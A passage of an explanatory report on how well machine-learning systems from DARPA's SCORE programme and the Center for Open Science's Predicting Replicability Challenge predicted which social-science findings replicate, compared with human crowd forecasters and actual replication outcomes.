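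Another addition was meant to capture what a claim asserts. In *Extracting Fine-Grained Knowledge Graphs of Scientific Claims* (2021), Magnusson and Friedman trained a model to recognise relations between variables, such as one causing, predicting or exceeding another. From the sentence "flexible hours increase job satisfaction", such a model should extract a causal link between hours and satisfaction. Gelman and colleagues wanted to use these relations to connect claims within and between papers, which the early argument structures could not do. *From Unstructured Text to Causal Knowledge Graphs* (2022) reports that the training material had only 901 sentences, some of them from medical papers, and that most datasets for this kind of work are about ten times larger.

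Argument structures remained part of the approach to the end, since Rajtmajer and colleagues list "semantic parsing with argument structures" among the methods in SCORE's final evaluation. The programme's guide, the Center for Open Science's *SCORE*, refers readers to their paper's supporting information for details of the final systems.

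## How did the machines compare with human forecasters and real replications?

Rajtmajer and colleagues built all three systems to predict human scores, then compared the machines' scores with those of the experts and with actual replication outcomes. The machines gave roughly the same mix of high and low scores as the experts, but the machines' scores did not distinguish the claims that replicated from those that failed.

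### What the replications showed

Tyner and colleagues reported that 55.1% of 274 claims from 164 papers replicated. The rate is 49.3% when each paper counts equally, because some papers contributed several claims. A forecaster who predicted success for every claim would have been right 55% of the time, so a useful one has to do clearly better.

In about 40% of the papers, the replication found no significant effect, and in about 10% it found a significant effect with the opposite pattern. Effects were also smaller in the replications. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

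This shrinkage makes replication outcomes hard for anyone to predict. The typical replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. For a correlation of 0.25, that chance of detection requires a sample of about 330 people. If the true correlation is 0.10, a study of that size has about a 44% chance of finding a significant result, so even a forecaster who knew the true size of the effect could predict the outcome little better than chance.

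### How well people did

SCORE's two crowd teams forecast the replicability of claims from 3,000 papers. Replication Markets rewarded people for answering surveys and trading shares tied to replication outcomes, and treated the market prices as forecasts. repliCATS had groups discuss claims under a structured procedure, then combined the members' forecasts mathematically. Mody and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers*, checked both methods against 37 high-powered replications:

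| | Replication Markets | repliCATS |
|---|---|---|
| Median AUC (range) | 0.76 (0.72 to 0.82) | 0.76 (0.68 to 0.81) |
| Accuracy (range) | 73% (68% to 76%) | 68% (59% to 78%) |

The ranges probably reflect different ways of turning people's answers into forecasts. The Center for Open Science quotes only each team's best result, 76% for repliCATS and 78% for Replication Markets, and appears to have swapped the two figures. The apparent swap matters little because the figures differ by only one claim, 28 versus 29 correct out of 37. Choosing the best of several methods after seeing the outcomes overstates both teams' accuracy, and even these figures are below DARPA's 80% target.

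With a sample of only 37, the 95% confidence interval around 73% is also wide, from about 57% to 85%. The New York Times reported that the experts were right about three-quarters of the time on 132 replications. A sample that large would make the human benchmark much more precise, but that count doesn't match the one in Mody and colleagues' abstract.

### How well the machines did

According to the Center for Open Science, none of the three systems was consistently effective at predicting which claims would replicate. Neither the Center's summary nor Rajtmajer and colleagues' abstract ranks the systems or gives separate figures for them.

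The modest match between the spread of the machines' scores and that of the human scores is weak evidence of success, because the experts' scores would have the same spread even if someone shuffled them at random among the claims.

*Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) pools the results for people and machines. Across the sets of predictions, the median correlation with replicability was 0.23, and the range was −0.10 to 0.47. If half the claims replicate and the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a correlation of 0.23 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.63, and the range to AUCs from about 0.44 to 0.77. The crowds' AUC of 0.76 would put them near the top, so many of the lower values probably came from the machines, but the pooled figures can't confirm this.

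Two of SCORE's leaders sounded slightly more hopeful when they spoke to The New York Times. Andrew Tyner thought that "there might be some there there." Brian Nosek, who directs the Center for Open Science, said that AI was "picking up some kind of signal" but would need to be much more accurate before it could be used on its own.

These remarks are compatible with the negative result, because a real signal can be too weak to detect. To be clearly different from guessing, an AUC would have to reach about 0.69 on 37 replications, but only about 0.57 on all 274 claims. Nosek and Tyner may also have been thinking of newer systems, since by then the Center had run two rounds of an open competition and the second had gone much better.

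### Possible reasons for the failure

Nosek told Brown (2026), in *A More Mature Approach to Credibility Is Needed to Build Trust in Science*, that the "easy answer" to why the machines did badly was "we don't know". He added that SCORE's systems used the leading methods of 2019, before large language models were in general use. There are several other possible explanations, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

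The machines may have been poor at separating good claims from bad ones partly because they learned to imitate experts. Imitation alone can't explain this, because the experts' scores did separate the claims, and a perfect copy would have done so too. But the machines copied the experts poorly, which compounded the experts' own frequent errors.

MACROSCORE's results allow a rough estimate. Its best combined version had a Kendall's tau of 0.189 on the SCORE papers, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.29 with the target scores. The crowds' AUC of 0.76 implies a correlation of about 0.45 between their forecasts and the outcomes. If the machine knew nothing about replication except what it had learned from the experts, its own correlation with outcomes would be

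0.29 × 0.45 ≈ 0.13

or an AUC of about 0.57. A signal that faint would be easy to miss and of little practical use. This is only an illustration, since it assumes that the target scores were as good as the crowds' forecasts on the 37 replications. A proper test would train the same system once on expert scores and once on replication outcomes, and SCORE's published summaries describe no such comparison. Penn State's experience suggests that outcomes alone would not have solved the problem. The market that Chakravorti and colleagues tested had learned from 402 real outcomes, and it still predicted success for all 30 test claims.

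Another possible cause is that most of those outcomes came from psychology and economics, so a system trained on them had very few examples of, say, school-record analyses to learn from. This explanation is plausible, but testing it would require machine results on far more claims per field than the 30-claim experiment had.

The features may also have described papers and their authors rather than individual claims. A journal's prestige or an author's citation count is the same for every claim in a paper, even if one claim replicates and another fails. Abatayo and colleagues' results give this some support. They compared SCORE's measures of reproducibility, robustness and replicability with other potential indicators of credibility, and the median strength of the correlations was only 0.08. The strongest was 0.55, so some indicators may be worth keeping, but most would add very little by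 themselves.

### The dispute over text-based models

A paper's text contains more detail about a claim than its citation record does, but researchers disagree about whether models can use the text reliably. They disagree mainly about the model trained on 388 replicated studies and applied to more than 14,000 psychology papers. Molly Crockett, a psychologist at Princeton, led a group that criticised it in *The limitations of machine learning models for predicting scientific replicability* (2023). Two of her co-authors set out the objections in *ML is useful for many things, but not for predicting scientific replicability* (AI Snake Oil, 2023).

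The group argued that 388 papers were far too few to train the model, and that the 14,000 papers came from journals and subfields very unlike those in the training set. Even small differences of this kind often make models less accurate. They also expected that once funders relied on the model, authors would learn which wording earned a high score and the model would stop working. These predictions are reasonable, but the group did not report testing them on new replications.

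Mottelson and Kontogiorgos removed duplicate papers and conflicting labels, which left 348 papers. On these, their improved model reached an AUC of 0.76, slightly better than the original's 0.74, so the data errors had not created the apparent success. But the model's predictions were related to 75 of 220 features of language style, such as the number of nouns. Only five of these relationships remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. In one fairly strong relationship, papers with more named entities (mentions of particular people, places or organisations) tended to get lower scores.

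The original team answered both groups in *Reply to Crockett et al. and Mottelson and Kontogiorgos* (Wu, Yang and Uzzi, 2023). According to AI Snake Oil, which represents one side of the dispute, the reply did not engage with the substance of the criticism. The same article acknowledges that the team had tried training the model on one subfield and testing it on another. It objects that all the papers came from journals usually considered prestigious, and that earlier replicators had thought each paper important enough to repeat.

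*The Language of Non Replicable Research*, which covers 299 replicated studies in psychology and behavioural economics, provides more evidence that text helps. Adding the text improved predictions for papers the model had not seen, even after accounting for a large set of other information about each paper. But the test papers came from the same two fields as the training papers, so the result doesn't address the objection about new subfields.

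### The Predicting Replicability Challenge

The Center for Open Science launched a public competition in 2025 that partly tested some of these explanations. The center still had unpublished SCORE outcomes, so teams could not look up the answers. It offered an initial training set of 300 outcomes from earlier replications and let each team submit up to three sets of scores per round, counting only the best.

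| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 132 from SCORE | 130 from SCORE | 41 on health behaviour |
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Teams with a Brier score below 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Share of claims that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Median AUC | 0.53 | 0.66 | – |
| Median accuracy | 51% | 63% | – |

The AUC and accuracy figures come from a preprint on the first two rounds, also called *Predicting Replicability Challenge*.

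The teams did badly in Round 1. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025) reports that all ten beat random scores, which would average a Brier score of about 0.33, but none did better than answering 0.5 for every claim. Claims in the teams' top-rated fifth were only four percentage points more likely to replicate than those in the bottom-rated fifth.

This weakens two of the explanations for SCORE's result: older technology and a lack of detailed information about each claim. Nosek told Brown that the first-round entries included large language models, so newer technology was not enough. The teams had also received the wording of each result and, where available, its effect size and p-value, details that Penn State's extractor had often missed or did not search for.

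For round 2, the Center for Open Science released the 132 outcomes from round 1 as extra training data. This time every team's best set of scores beat 0.25. About 78% of the claims in the top-rated fifth replicated, compared with about 33% in the bottom-rated fifth. The scores still overlapped a great deal. The Center reported that they centred around 0.5 for claims that failed to replicate and close to 0.6 for claims that replicated.

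The improvement fits the idea that SCORE's machines had too few relevant outcomes to learn from. But the competition was not a controlled experiment, because seven of the 15 teams were new and returning teams could change their methods as well as their training data.

The comparison may also be flawed, because claims from the same paper could have appeared in both of the first two rounds. A model could then have learned in round 1 that a paper was sound and used this in round 2. The two rounds used 262 claims, nearly as many as the 274 that SCORE replicated, and those 274 came from just 164 papers. In its reports on the rounds, the Center does not say whether it kept each paper's claims in the same round.

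Round 3 avoided this problem by taking its claims from a separate effort, the Replicability Project: Health Behavior. Only eight of the 15 teams beat 0.25, but their scores separated the claims fairly well. The Center for Open Science found that 61% of the top-rated fifth replicated, against 29% of the bottom-rated fifth. This is encouraging evidence that the models had learned something they could apply to new material, but it is not strong, because each fifth contained only about eight claims and all the teams scored the same 41.

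Calibration suffered more. The Center splits the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error

Uncertainty depends only on the base rate and was almost the same in all three rounds. Resolution, which measures how well the scores separate claims with different replication rates, fell modestly. Calibration error grew, particularly among the claims with the highest scores, which replicated much less often than the teams had predicted.

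The Center suggests that teams may have expected a replication rate like those of the earlier rounds, which would have been about ten percentage points too high. This error could explain only a small part of the decline. If scores are otherwise well calibrated, raising them all by 0.10 adds 0.10², or 0.01, to the Brier score. That could push a borderline team above 0.25, but it would not produce the several relatively high Brier scores the Center reports. Some models probably gave overconfident scores to individual claims in an unfamiliar field, as critics of text-based models would have expected.

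Even so, the best systems had improved considerably since SCORE. According to the preprint on the first two rounds, the top models matched or beat earlier efforts to predict the same claims, depending on which are compared. Nosek told Brown that the machines were getting close to the human assessments. The typical team was further behind, with a median AUC of 0.66 in round 2 against 0.76 for both crowds, although the crowds' figure comes from a different and smaller set of claims. The Center for Open Science wants models to score consistently below 0.20 before it considers automated prediction workable for evaluating research.

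The Center for Open Science's reports on the three rounds do not describe how the winning systems worked, so readers cannot tell whether better models or better training data accounted for the results. The competition's rules require every team to publish a detailed description of its methods. The Center also promised a fuller analysis for autumn 2026, including a comparison with SCORE's own automated predictions.
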